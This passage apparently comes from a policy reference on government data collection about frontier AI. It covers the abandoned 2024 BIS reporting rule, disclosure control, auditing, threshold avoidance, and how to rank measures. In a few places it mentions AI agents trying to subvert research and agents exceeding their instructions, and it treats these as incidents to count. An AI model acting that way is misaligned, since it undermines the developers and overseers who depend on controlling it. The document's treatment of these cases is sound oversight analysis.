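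A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as hospitals' internal safety records, insurance claims or developers' confidential reports to a regulator. Even then, severe incidents are more likely than minor ones to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. Estimating the total separately for each severity level reduces this error if each level has enough matches.

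## Getting data from a handful of firms

Most business statistics come from thousands of firms. If one small shop misreads a question or ignores the form, the national total hardly changes, and statisticians can replace a missing answer with the average of similar shops. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen important respondents and no two are alike, so if the largest doesn't answer, statisticians can't estimate its figures from the others'.

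The answers are also unusually sensitive. A rival who knew how much compute a developer had set aside for the spring could estimate the size of the developer's next model. Outsiders can check very little of what a developer reports, because satellite images don't show what a data centre's chips are doing.

### The American proposal of September 2024

The nearest thing to routine collection of these figures is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 but never put into effect. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, drafted it under an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. BIS had sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, and the rule would have made reporting quarterly.

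Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), a company had to notify BIS if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same applied to acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second, on machines linked at over 300 gigabits per second. About 50,000 H100 chips reach that speed on 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take 29 days to complete 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds roughly match. But BIS did not specify a number format, and if speed is measured on 16-bit numbers, a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to qualify.

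| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notification of large runs and clusters | 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Corrections to an incomplete return | 14 days after BIS asks |
| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days |
| Confirmation that there is nothing to report | Each quarterly date, for seven quarters after a notification |

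BIS's questions had to cover training activities and their security, who owned and held the model's parameters, the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and other matters of safety or national security. The notifications would have been more useful for building a consistent series, because they would have given BIS a quarterly count of large runs and clusters. Much of the other information would have been descriptive text, and BIS could have changed the questions each quarter.

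The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment increasingly relied on AI models, so the government had to know who was developing them and how safe they were. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns against the use of emergency powers, called this a misuse of the Act and wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. The Act explicitly allows industry studies, but quarterly reporting with no end date goes well beyond an occasional study.

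### How much work the reports would have been

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. That averages 333 hours per company with 15 companies and 1,000 with five, so 333 is the lowest average BIS's figures allow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took 333 hours to be the maximum per company and, after surveying its members, called the estimate too low. The technology industry association CCIA (2024) also called the estimate far too low, but neither group offered one of its own.

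Even 1,000 hours is only about half of one employee's working year, a small cost for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. But the work would fall on people who are in short supply. The Chamber listed the teams that run the computing infrastructure, build and test models, and forecast customers' needs, along with the companies' lawyers.

The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA would have accepted half-yearly ones, with 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. The case for quarterly figures on training compute is strong. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a figure is too low by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 after three months and four to five after a year. Safety tests are timed to model releases, so asking about them every quarter would produce little information. A sensible compromise is a quarterly form with a few numbers on compute and a longer one each year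 or with each new model.

Other complaints concerned the drafting, and several were fair. Both groups asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said that companies with no changes could file a simple notice, but the rule itself allowed this only for companies with no large runs or clusters to report. CCIA found the definition of a training run unclear and wanted consistent guidance on measuring compute. It also objected to sending sensitive data by email, and both groups wanted the data explicitly exempted from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records.

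Some critics thought BIS was asking the wrong companies for data or asking for too little. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) warned that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) called for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips.

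### What replaced it

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that he also told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI models. In February 2026, a public record of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still showed no final rule. The January 2024 survey appears to have been the only round of data collection.

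The legal power lasted longer than the proposal. In November 2026, officials used section 705 to launch a survey of about 500 manufacturers on industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). BIS could presumably survey a dozen AI developers in the same way. But Congress has to keep renewing the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse in October and November 2025, so a quarterly series would have had no legal basis on its October reporting date. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Officials launched the 3D printing survey after that date, so they evidently regarded section 705 as still in force.

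No direct successor has appeared. In June 2026, the President signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily. The framework for these reviews is confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the President in September to publish it.

BIS's rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips comes closer, though it concerns exports. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. That amount is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments to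 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the recipient is based in the United States, in which case the exporter must file monthly reports.

These reports could help count American-owned chips in the five countries. Suppliers must also obtain information on how data centres check their customers, which could help establish who uses the chips. But the rule does not require information about training runs or about clusters inside the United States. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

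### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the President and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge.

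An auditor who already has access to a company could check the figures it submits to a data collector, and the board committee could take responsibility for them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to settle how to count synthetic data or measure the share of research that AI leads. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

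The Accord supplies no figures. It requires no common measure or schedule, and the internal team and the auditor report to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and there is no single method of testing, so two companies' audits may not be comparable. Amazon and Microsoft, whose records could show who rents much of the world's AI compute, didn't sign. A government task force announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It could propose firmer requirements.

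### When a total gives away a firm

Once a collector has the figures, publishing only the total may still reveal what one company reported. Suppose three invented developers, Ash, Beech and Cedar, report 60, 35 and 5 units of training compute, and the collector publishes the total of 100. Beech can subtract its own 35 to learn that Ash and Cedar together used 65. Cedar's figure can't be negative, so Beech knows that Ash, its main rival, used at most 65, which is only 5 more than Ash reported.

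Statisticians use the p% rule to decide whether that is too close. The office may publish a total only if

total − largest − second largest ≥ p/100 × largest.

The left side is the margin of error that the second-largest firm faces when it estimates the largest firm's figure. With p = 15, the margin must be at least 9, which is 15 per cent of 60. It is 5, so the office withholds the total. A simpler rule that required at least three respondents would have allowed the office to publish it.

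The current European guide is the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), and national offices write their own guidance. Ireland's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen) lists the p% rule alongside a minimum number of respondents and a limit on how far a few firms may dominate a total. It also covers secondary disclosure. If an office withheld the developers' total of 100 but published 130 for all organisations and 30 for universities, anyone could recover it by subtraction, so the office has to withhold one of those figures too.

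The rule is also harder to apply to frontier AI because some developers publish their own figures. If Cedar announced that it had used 5 units, Beech could calculate Ash's figure exactly. An office would have to treat every published figure as known to all respondents before applying the rule.

The main remedies all give up some information.

| Remedy | What the office publishes | Effect on Ash's secrecy | Cost |
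|---|---|---|---|
| Range | "90 to 110" | Beech can only conclude that Ash used at most 75, a margin of 15 | Growth within the range is invisible |
| Delay | 100, a year late | Beech learns an old figure; Ash may now be using 240 | Too late for urgent decisions |
| Index | Growth since a base year, without the level | Beech has no total to subtract from | A leak of one year's level reveals every other year's |
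| Wider group | A total that includes smaller developers using at least 4 more units | The margin rises to at least 9 | The total no longer covers only the frontier |
| Consent | 100 | Ash accepts the risk | A firm can refuse at any time |

Giving ranges instead of exact figures works better for compute than for most economic quantities because compute grows so fast. If each range ends at twice its starting value, a total that grows fourfold a year moves up two ranges a year, so forecasters can still follow the trend. Forecasters can also use old data if the series is consistent, but grid planners need figures before a data centre opens. An index is risky because rivals could combine it with existing outside estimates of the world's compute to work out rough totals.

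Adding four quarters together would not help. If the firms' shares stayed the same, the annual figures would be 240, 140 and 20, and the margin of 20 would still fall short of the required 36.

Consent from the largest firm may not be enough. Ash can subtract its own 60 from the total and learn that Beech used at most 40. That is 5 more than Beech's actual figure of 35, a margin of 14.3 per cent. The limit is 15 per cent, so Beech would have to consent too. Firms may also withdraw consent when their figures are embarrassing, which would cause the same bias as selective disclosure of training compute. Asking for consent several years in advance would reduce that risk.

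### Statistics or supervision

Secrecy rules protect a firm from its rivals, but not from the government department that receives its answers. A department that collects answers for statistical use is barred from using them against the firm, but one that collects them for regulatory use may investigate the firm, fine it or impose new controls.

The 2024 proposal was regulatory in this sense. BIS promised to keep answers confidential, and section 705 bars publication unless the President decides that secrecy is contrary to national defence. But in *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting Development* (2024), the law firm Mayer Brown expected the reports to alert BIS to activity that might justify further licensing controls, so a company's lawyers would have had good reason to read every question as narrowly as possible.

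The difference matters most for figures that depend on how hard a company looks. Suppose Alder's developer searches its logs for attempts by AI agents to subvert research. A thorough search may find 40 attempts, and a casual one five. A statistician would want the thorough count, but if a regulator could delay Alder's release because of it, the developer would do better to search casually. Still, it would be hard to defend a system that forbade officials to act on an immediate danger they learned of from a statistical return.

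A workable compromise is for the regulator to share what it collects under its own powers with the statisticians, who never pass back what firms tell them in confidence. Firms report serious incidents directly to the regulator under the reporting laws. They would have to know in advance which forms go to the regulator and which go to the statisticians.

### Three possible collectors

The best argument for having a statistical office collect the data is the trust it has built over decades. It has secrecy laws, staff who apply disclosure rules like the p% rule every day, and experience keeping definitions stable when governments change. Firms already send it figures on staff, research spending and investment, so headcount and the capital share of R&D would fit its existing work. But it would struggle to notice if a developer left reinforcement learning out of its reported training compute.

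An AI regulator or safety institute has staff who would notice an implausible answer. If it also tests the models, it can compare a developer's declared compute with what the model can do. A regulator can compel answers and act on them. The EU's AI Office is already due to receive notifications of large models and serious incidents, so asking it for data first would spare firms from reporting the same information twice. An institute that tests models but can't punish anyone might get franker answers than a regulator, but firms could refuse it more easily.

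An independent research body can start without a law, as Epoch AI did, and can cover several countries and change its methods within weeks. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a developer may also open its records to outsiders. But Anthropic could redact the result, and a developer can end such an arrangement at any time. Research bodies are therefore well suited to testing measures that don't yet have an agreed definition, but they shouldn't be the only source of data that a law depends on.

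The regulator or institute is best placed to collect data on training compute and large clusters, because mistakes in these returns are technical and the collector needs the expertise to spot them. A statistical office should decide what can be published and when, so that the regulator can't hold back an inconvenient total. Research bodies can then compare the published figures with their own.

### Checking the answers

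An auditor checks a sample of a company's claims against its records. For training compute, this could mean choosing one month, adding up the chip hours in the logs and comparing the total with the cloud provider's invoices. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can question staff, which helps with claims that invoices can't confirm, such as how much of the company's research AI leads. Evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill may hesitate to challenge it, so someone other than the company should choose them and decide what they may publish.

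The regulator can use power and chip data to make a cruder check from outside. At full speed, Alder's chips could have performed about 8.6 × 10^26 operations during the 100 days of training. If the developer reported only 9 × 10^25, that would imply a utilisation of about 10 per cent, well below the usual range. Idle chips would have used little electricity. But suppose the meter recorded 300,000 megawatt-hours, out of the 360,000 that a 150-megawatt site could use in 100 days. The chips were then busy most of the time, and the regulator should ask what they were doing. There may be an innocent explanation, such as serving customers.

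Such checks work better when the two figures come from different parties. A chip registry like the one Chaudhry wanted would let officials compare a developer's declared clusters with suppliers' sales. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A confidential channel lets employees report what meters and invoices don't record, such as a failed safety test that a company left out of its return.

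The Defense Production Act would have given BIS stronger tools, including inspections and sworn testimony, but the 2024 proposal included no plan to use them regularly. With so few respondents, a regulator could audit them all every year.

### Staying just under the threshold

A company can also avoid reporting without lying by keeping its clusters at or below the threshold. Alder's cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for a total of exactly 10^20. The proposed rule covered only clusters above that total, so one more chip would have made Alder's cluster reportable.

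Training runs are easier to adjust. The threshold of 10^26 applied to each run, not to the finished model, so Alder's developer might have divided its 3.5 × 10^26 operations into four runs of just under 9 × 10^25, each continuing where the last one stopped. BIS could have argued that the four were a single run, since it defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, but the rule didn't settle the point. Counting all the compute that goes into a model, as the EU does, removes this option. BIS's export rule of November 2026 closes a similar gap for clusters by adding up the computing power of linked data centres that share work.

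Avoidance also distorts the statistics. If three developers hold their models at 9 × 10^25, progress will appear to have slowed in a count of models above 10^26. One remedy is to collect data from well below the level at which duties begin, for example from 3 × 10^25 if that level is 10^26. Officials could then see models clustering just below 10^26, but with so few models they would have to ask the developers whether this was a coincidence.

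Another remedy is to name the respondents each year and ask each for its total training compute, whatever the size of its runs. The 2024 proposal took a small step towards this. Once a company had notified BIS of a large run or cluster, it had to keep confirming for seven quarters that it had nothing more to report, so it could not stop responding as soon as it dropped below the threshold.

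## Choosing the order

The half a dozen companies asked for data won't answer a hundred questions, so whoever collects it has to decide which figures to request first. A measure's readiness indicates how soon collection could start, but not how useful the figure would be.

### What a measure is worth to a decision

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision with a measure instead of without it. Suppose a regulator decides every quarter whether to order extra safeguards, which cost 10 units and prevent a loss of 100 that otherwise has an 8 per cent chance of happening. The expected cost is 8 if the regulator never orders them and 10 if it always does, so with no further information it should not order them.

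Now suppose the regulator has a measure that gives a warning 80 per cent of the time when the loss is coming, but sometimes gives one when it isn't. The table compares two versions of this measure.

| | 10% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct warning | 8% × 80% = 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Chance of a false warning | 92% × 10% = 9.2% | 92% × 50% = 46% |
| Cost of acting on warnings | 1.56 | 5.24 |
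| Cost of losses it misses | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Total expected cost | 3.16 | 6.84 |
| Gain compared with 8 | 4.84 | 1.16 |

A vague definition could easily produce the second version. If an "attempt by AI to subvert research" included every instruction an agent misunderstood, half of all harmless quarters might trigger a warning. A better definition would be worth 4.84 − 1.16 = 3.68 units per decision, or almost 15 a year. A government can compare that with the cost of the expert meetings and trials.

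The same measure can be worthless for another decision. If the chance of the loss started at 50 per cent, a quarter without a warning would lower it only to 18 per cent, even with the better version of the measure. Acting is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10 per cent, so the regulator should act whether or not there is a warning, and it gains nothing from having the measure.

A related problem with many measures of AI research is that nobody has said what they would do with the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) asks what value of such metrics would indicate excessive risk. It observes that Anthropic has reported figures on productivity, AI's role in development and the oversight of agents without proposing levels that would trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy does have a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but that doesn't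 help an official interpret the other figures. A government could therefore make these measures more useful, without improving the measures themselves, by announcing what it would do at a given level.

### Conditional trees

Officials can rarely supply the probabilities that this calculation needs. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding informative questions by interviewing experts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

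FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range predictions. In about an hour, each person estimated the chance of extinction, named events that would change the estimate, and said by how much. They usually named events for three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The events and their effects form a branching diagram called a conditional tree. FRI's staff then turned the events into 75 questions precise enough to settle later without dispute.

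Eight superforecasters screened the questions at about a minute each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of a shorter list, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. The score is the share of uncertainty about the final outcome that the answer would remove on average. One standard measure of uncertainty is entropy,

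H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is zero when an outcome with probability p is certain and highest when p is 50 per cent. On this scale, the better version of the regulator's measure removes about 34 per cent of the uncertainty about the loss, and the vague version about 5 per cent.

For events up to 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. No question removed much of the uncertainty. The most informative, about AI systems killing more than a million people without an effective response, removed 6.3 per cent. The next, about AI systems shutting many people out of bank accounts, elections or travel, removed 3.6 per cent, largely because of one forecaster for whom it removed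 25 per cent.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments that mostly track AI capabilities and investment may be overvaluing those signals, at least for judging extinction risk. Their scores give this only mixed support. A question about whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, would double every two years ranked third of 23 among the superforecasters.

The ranking also depended on who answered. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions. They found it most informative to ask whether any highly general AI system would show good signs of being safe by 2070. That question ranked seventh of 13 among the superforecasters, who were much less worried. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports a similar split in a related project, where the worried group learned most from questions about making AI systems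 do what people intend, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrated harm. How valuable a measure is therefore depends on who will use it.

The rankings are weak evidence because there were so few participants. Forecasters often began with probabilities that contradicted one another, and nobody knows how accurate such long-range forecasts are. The quick screening was also unreliable. A question that FRI picked at random from the bottom half came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

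The interview is the most useful part of FRI's process for someone planning a data collection. A planner can ask each user which decision is coming up, what figure would change it, and how likely that figure is. FRI recommends developing only one or two questions from each interview, because the full process took a lot of work. Its scores don't transfer directly, because they concern extinction by 2100, which is an outcome and not a decision. With a false-alarm rate of 65 per cent, a warning would raise the regulator's estimate of the probability of the loss from 8 to 9.7 per cent, which reduces uncertainty slightly but never justifies acting.

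McCaslin and colleagues hoped that language models could make the process cheaper. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Each model proposed a smaller question that would be answered sooner, and the researchers measured how much the market price moved around the time of that answer. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing. Newer models may do better, but for now models are better suited to drafting a list of candidates than to choosing from it.

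### What the formula leaves out

A collector that starts late may never recover the missing years. Analysts can use satellite archives and old invoices to reconstruct a data centre's growth long afterwards, but they can't ask last year's researchers how they were using AI at the time, and a developer may have deleted the logs. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that AI leads rose so fast in 2026 that a shared measure starting in August would have missed most of the rise. An easy precaution is to ask companies to keep certain records now, even if nobody has agreed how to count them.

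Timing also matters because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns, many of its metrics describe automation that has already happened, so there may be little time to intervene once they show a worrying trend. Automating the last few tasks that hold up progress could also accelerate it greatly while changing the metrics only slightly.

Some measures are of little use without others. The incident rate, for example, cannot be calculated without exposure data, so it is better to value the rate and its components together and schedule them in the order they are needed. A planner who ranked each measure separately would put exposure last, because it informs no decision on its own, and this would delay the incident rate.

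Records also need a common model identifier, a code for each version of each model. In the story of Alder, the developer would name the model in its compute return, a testing institute might name the model's March update, and the hospital might name only the booking software in its report. An analyst can't connect the three without a shared code. Even a fuller set of records than Costa's would be hard to join if the names were inconsistent. Although the identifier is not itself an indicator, most of the measures below depend on it.

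Finally, a measure can become less informative when people have a reason to improve the number, an effect known as Goodhart's law. CNA's *Goodhart's Law* (2022), a report on military analysis, describes how people seeking a reward can improve a system's measured performance while damaging the system itself. If a developer searched its logs less carefully to keep its incident count low, and this cut the share of losses that the regulator's measure catches from 80 to 40 per cent, the gain would fall from 4.84 to 1.96 units. Planners should expect a measure to lose some of its value once it triggers penalties, and should keep a second source of data that doesn't trigger them.

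### Four rules for choosing, and the case for waiting

Suppose a team can build an easy measure in one year or a hard one in five. Once finished, the easy measure is worth 6 units a year and the hard one 10.

| Order | Easy measure | Hard measure | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy first | 9 years × 6 = 54 | 4 years × 10 = 40 | 94 |
| Hard first | 4 years × 6 = 24 | 5 years × 10 = 50 | 74 |
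| Both at once, with two teams | 54 | 50 | 104 |

Starting with the measures that are most ready produces benefits early and delays the others only slightly. It also lets a new office learn to handle companies' data before it asks for anything contentious. But the calculation assumes that nobody has the easy measure yet. Many measures of frontier AI are ready because an outside group already publishes them, so an official version would add little. If the official version added only 1 unit a year, starting with the hard measure would give 54 units over ten years, while starting with the easy one would give 49.

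One argument for building the most valuable measures first is that companies will answer only a limited number of questions, so none should be trivial. Strong demand can also speed up the work, as it did for the G20's template for the largest global institutions. But this rule ignores how long each measure takes to build. In the table, the hard measure is worth more each year but takes five times as long. Dividing each measure's yearly value by the years of work gives 6 for the easy one and 2 for the hard one, which correctly puts the easy one first. When the easy measure is worth only 1, the same calculation correctly puts it second.

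Running both tracks at once gives the best result in the table, for the same six years of work in total. It suits frontier AI because the two tracks partly need different people. Lawyers and engineers at the companies answer the requests, while statisticians and outside researchers can do much of the work on definitions. The conceptual track could drag on for years, as it did for the G20's figures on household distribution, so each definition needs a date by which someone decides whether to collect the measure, narrow it or give up.

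Building measures in the order of their legal deadlines is practical because companies must prepare the figures anyway. If officials agree on a common format before New York's reporting law takes effect in January 2027, the first returns can begin a usable series. But legislators chose these subjects for their own reasons, and legal dates move, as they did for the EU's rules on high-risk systems. Deadlines are therefore a poor guide to which measures matter most, though they are a good guide to when a format has to be ready.

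The case for delaying new collections is convincing for expensive measures with vague definitions, but much weaker for figures that companies already hold. People who favour delay argue that the costs are certain and the benefits aren't, that definitions may be out of date before the first results, and that the engineers who would answer the questions have other work, including safety work. If the vague version of the regulator's measure cost 2 units a quarter to run, it would lose money, because it gains only 1.16. If the better version also cost 2 units a quarter, waiting a year would save 8 units but forgo gains of about 19. Any records that companies deleted during the wait would also be lost.

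### Scoring twelve measures

The table applies these points to twelve measures from the preceding sections. The scores and the schedule that follows are the reference's own judgement and come from no outside source. Readiness is 5 for a ready measure, 3 for one that is defined but not collected, and 1 for one that needs conceptual work. Value, from 1 to 5, is what the user would gain beyond the figures that already exist. Cost, also from 1 to 5, includes the work for both companies and collectors. The total is

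score = 2 × value + readiness − cost.

Value counts double because a ready and cheap measure is still a waste of effort if nobody needs it.

| Measure | Decision it would inform | Readiness | Value | Cost | Depends on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute per model | Which models to test before release | 3 | 5 | 2 | Model identifier, counting rules | 11 |
| Power by data centre | Where to build grid connections | 5 | 3 | 2 | Returns from operators of missing sites | 9 |
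| Serious incidents reported by law | Which failures to investigate | 3 | 4 | 2 | Model identifier, incident reference number | 9 |
| World stock of AI chips | Whether to revise a forecast of compute | 5 | 2 | 1 | Chip makers' accounts | 8 |
| Register of public incidents | Which emergencies to rehearse | 5 | 2 | 1 | Rule for admitting events | 8 |
| Compute by purpose | Whether to expect faster AI progress | 1 | 4 | 2 | Rules for borderline cases | 7 |
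| Incident rate | Whether to restrict a model | 1 | 5 | 4 | Incident count, exposure, checks on detection | 7 |
| AI chips by country | Where a government can enforce its rules | 3 | 3 | 3 | Operators' inventories | 6 |
| Capital share and researcher headcount | Whether AI is replacing research staff | 3 | 2 | 1 | Definition of a researcher | 6 |
| Share of research that AI leads | When to require more human oversight | 1 | 4 | 4 | Common task list, independent raters | 5 |
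| Staff survey on AI use | Which research tasks to study closely | 3 | 1 | 1 | Same questions at every company | 4 |
| Exposure by type of use | None on its own | 1 | 1 | 2 | Model identifier, unit for each type of incident | 1 |

The world stock of chips gets only 2 for value because Epoch AI already publishes a usable estimate. Pre-training compute gets 5 for value because the figure is missing for most closed models, which are the ones a regulator most needs to select from. Reported incidents cost little extra to collect because the laws already require the reports.

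Different people make the decisions, so a single list is a compromise. A grid planner would probably give data-centre power a 5 and pre-training compute a 1. Data-centre power would then score 13 and pre-training compute 3.

### When the weights change

The next table ranks the measures under four sets of weights. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Measure | Value × 2 | Readiness × 2 | Cost × 2 | Value × 4 |
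|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute per model | 1 | 4 | 3= | 1 |
| Power by data centre | 2= | 1= | 3= | 4= |
| Serious incidents reported by law | 2= | 5 | 5= | 2= |
| World stock of AI chips | 4= | 1= | 1= | 7= |
| Register of public incidents | 4= | 1= | 1= | 7= |
| Compute by purpose | 6= | 9 | 8 | 4= |
| Incident rate | 6= | 10 | 10= | 2= |
| AI chips by country | 8= | 7= | 9 | 7= |
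| Capital share and researcher headcount | 8= | 6 | 5= | 10 |
| Share of research that AI leads | 10 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Staff survey on AI use | 11 | 7= | 7 | 11 |
| Exposure by type of use | 12 | 12 | 10= | 12 |

Pre-training compute, data-centre power and reported incidents rank in the top five under all four sets of weights, though incidents tie for fifth when the weight on cost is doubled. A government can therefore start with these three before deciding how much weight to give cost or speed.

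The incident rate changes rank the most, from joint second when value dominates to tenth when readiness or cost counts double. Compute by purpose moves in the same direction, but less far. The world stock of chips and the public register move the other way, falling from joint first to joint seventh as value counts for more. People who disagree about the weights are therefore mainly disagreeing about whether to improve familiar figures or develop new ones.

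Changing a single score can affect the order just as much. If experts agreed on a definition for the share of research that AI leads, that measure's readiness score would rise from 1 to 3 and its overall score from 5 to 7, moving it from tenth place to joint sixth.

### A schedule

A simple schedule would start measures scoring 8 or more in the first year, those scoring 5 to 7 in years one to three, and the rest later. However, the staff survey moves to the first year because it is cheap and nobody can recover missed answers. Exposure moves earlier because the incident rate can't be calculated without it, and the rate moves later, until its components are available. The share of research that AI leads also waits until it is defined, although the trials start at once.

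| Period | Collect | Define or test |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Pre-training compute, data-centre power, incidents reported by law, world chip stock, public incident register, staff survey | Model identifier and incident reference number, categories of compute, units of exposure, rating of research tasks |
| After the first year, up to year three | Compute by purpose, exposure, AI chips by country, capital share and headcount | Incident rate for one type of failure, checks for undetected incidents, task ratings at several companies |
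| Later | Incident rate, share of research that AI leads | Replacements for measures that no longer work |

The first year takes less work than it seems to. Outside groups already produce the chip estimate and the incident register, so officials only have to adopt them and make sure someone would continue them if the publisher stopped. Existing laws already require the incident reports, and data-centre operators can supply the missing figures on power. The only new requests to developers are to report pre-training compute and answer a short yearly survey. The model identifier has to be ready in the first months, before the first returns arrive, because adding codes to old records is slow and often involves guessing.

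Testing the incident rate on a single type of failure in years one to three would limit the cost. Cases in which agents exceed their instructions are a good choice, since developers can count both the cases and the hours the agents run.

The riskiest choice in the schedule is to delay measuring the share of research that AI leads. If research is already accelerating, a good figure in year four may come too late to inform the decisions that depend on it. Officials can reduce this risk by publishing trial results as experimental figures from the first year and interpreting them alongside figures on compute by purpose once those are available. Anyone who expects very rapid progress has a reasonable case for giving this measure a higher value and paying several teams to work on its definition.

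### Revising and retiring measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* predicts that any set of metrics for AI research will need updating as people learn which effects matter most. A test needs replacing when the best models reach its ceiling, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. A definition needs revising when two analysts get different answers from the same records, or when many respondents report values just below a threshold. Sometimes only the interpretation of a metric needs to change. For example, the paper notes that headcount could stay high or even rise as research is automated, because human work may become more valuable until AI can do everything.

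An office should retire a measure when no user can name a decision it might still change, or when it costs more than it is worth. If the regulator's measure caught only 40 per cent of losses and gave 50 per cent false alarms, the chance of a loss after a warning would be 6.5 per cent. That is below the 10 per cent at which acting is worthwhile, so the regulator would do better to ignore the warnings and stop paying for them. An office can keep the old figures available after collection ends, since a later analyst may find them useful.

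A revised measure needs an overlap period in which the same respondents report both versions. Without one, users face a break in the series like the one in the American survey of AI use. There are too few developers for an office to give each version to half of them, so every developer has to supply both.

Suppose a revision adds synthetic data to the count of training compute, and one developer reports both versions for three quarters.

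| Quarter | Old version | New version | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 140 | 161 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 196 | 235 | 1.20 |

If the two versions had overlapped only in the third quarter, the office would have multiplied all the earlier figures by 1.20. That would have put the first quarter at 120 instead of 110, and growth over the period at 96 per cent instead of 114. The actual overlap of three quarters shows that the ratio between the versions is rising, so a fixed adjustment would be wrong.

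A year of overlap between the old and new versions of a measure is a sensible minimum for quarterly figures, and measures that change only when a new model comes out may need longer. Reporting both versions adds to the companies' work, so an office should group small revisions and make them on a date announced in advance. If a definition is seriously wrong, the office should correct it at once and clearly mark the break in the series.
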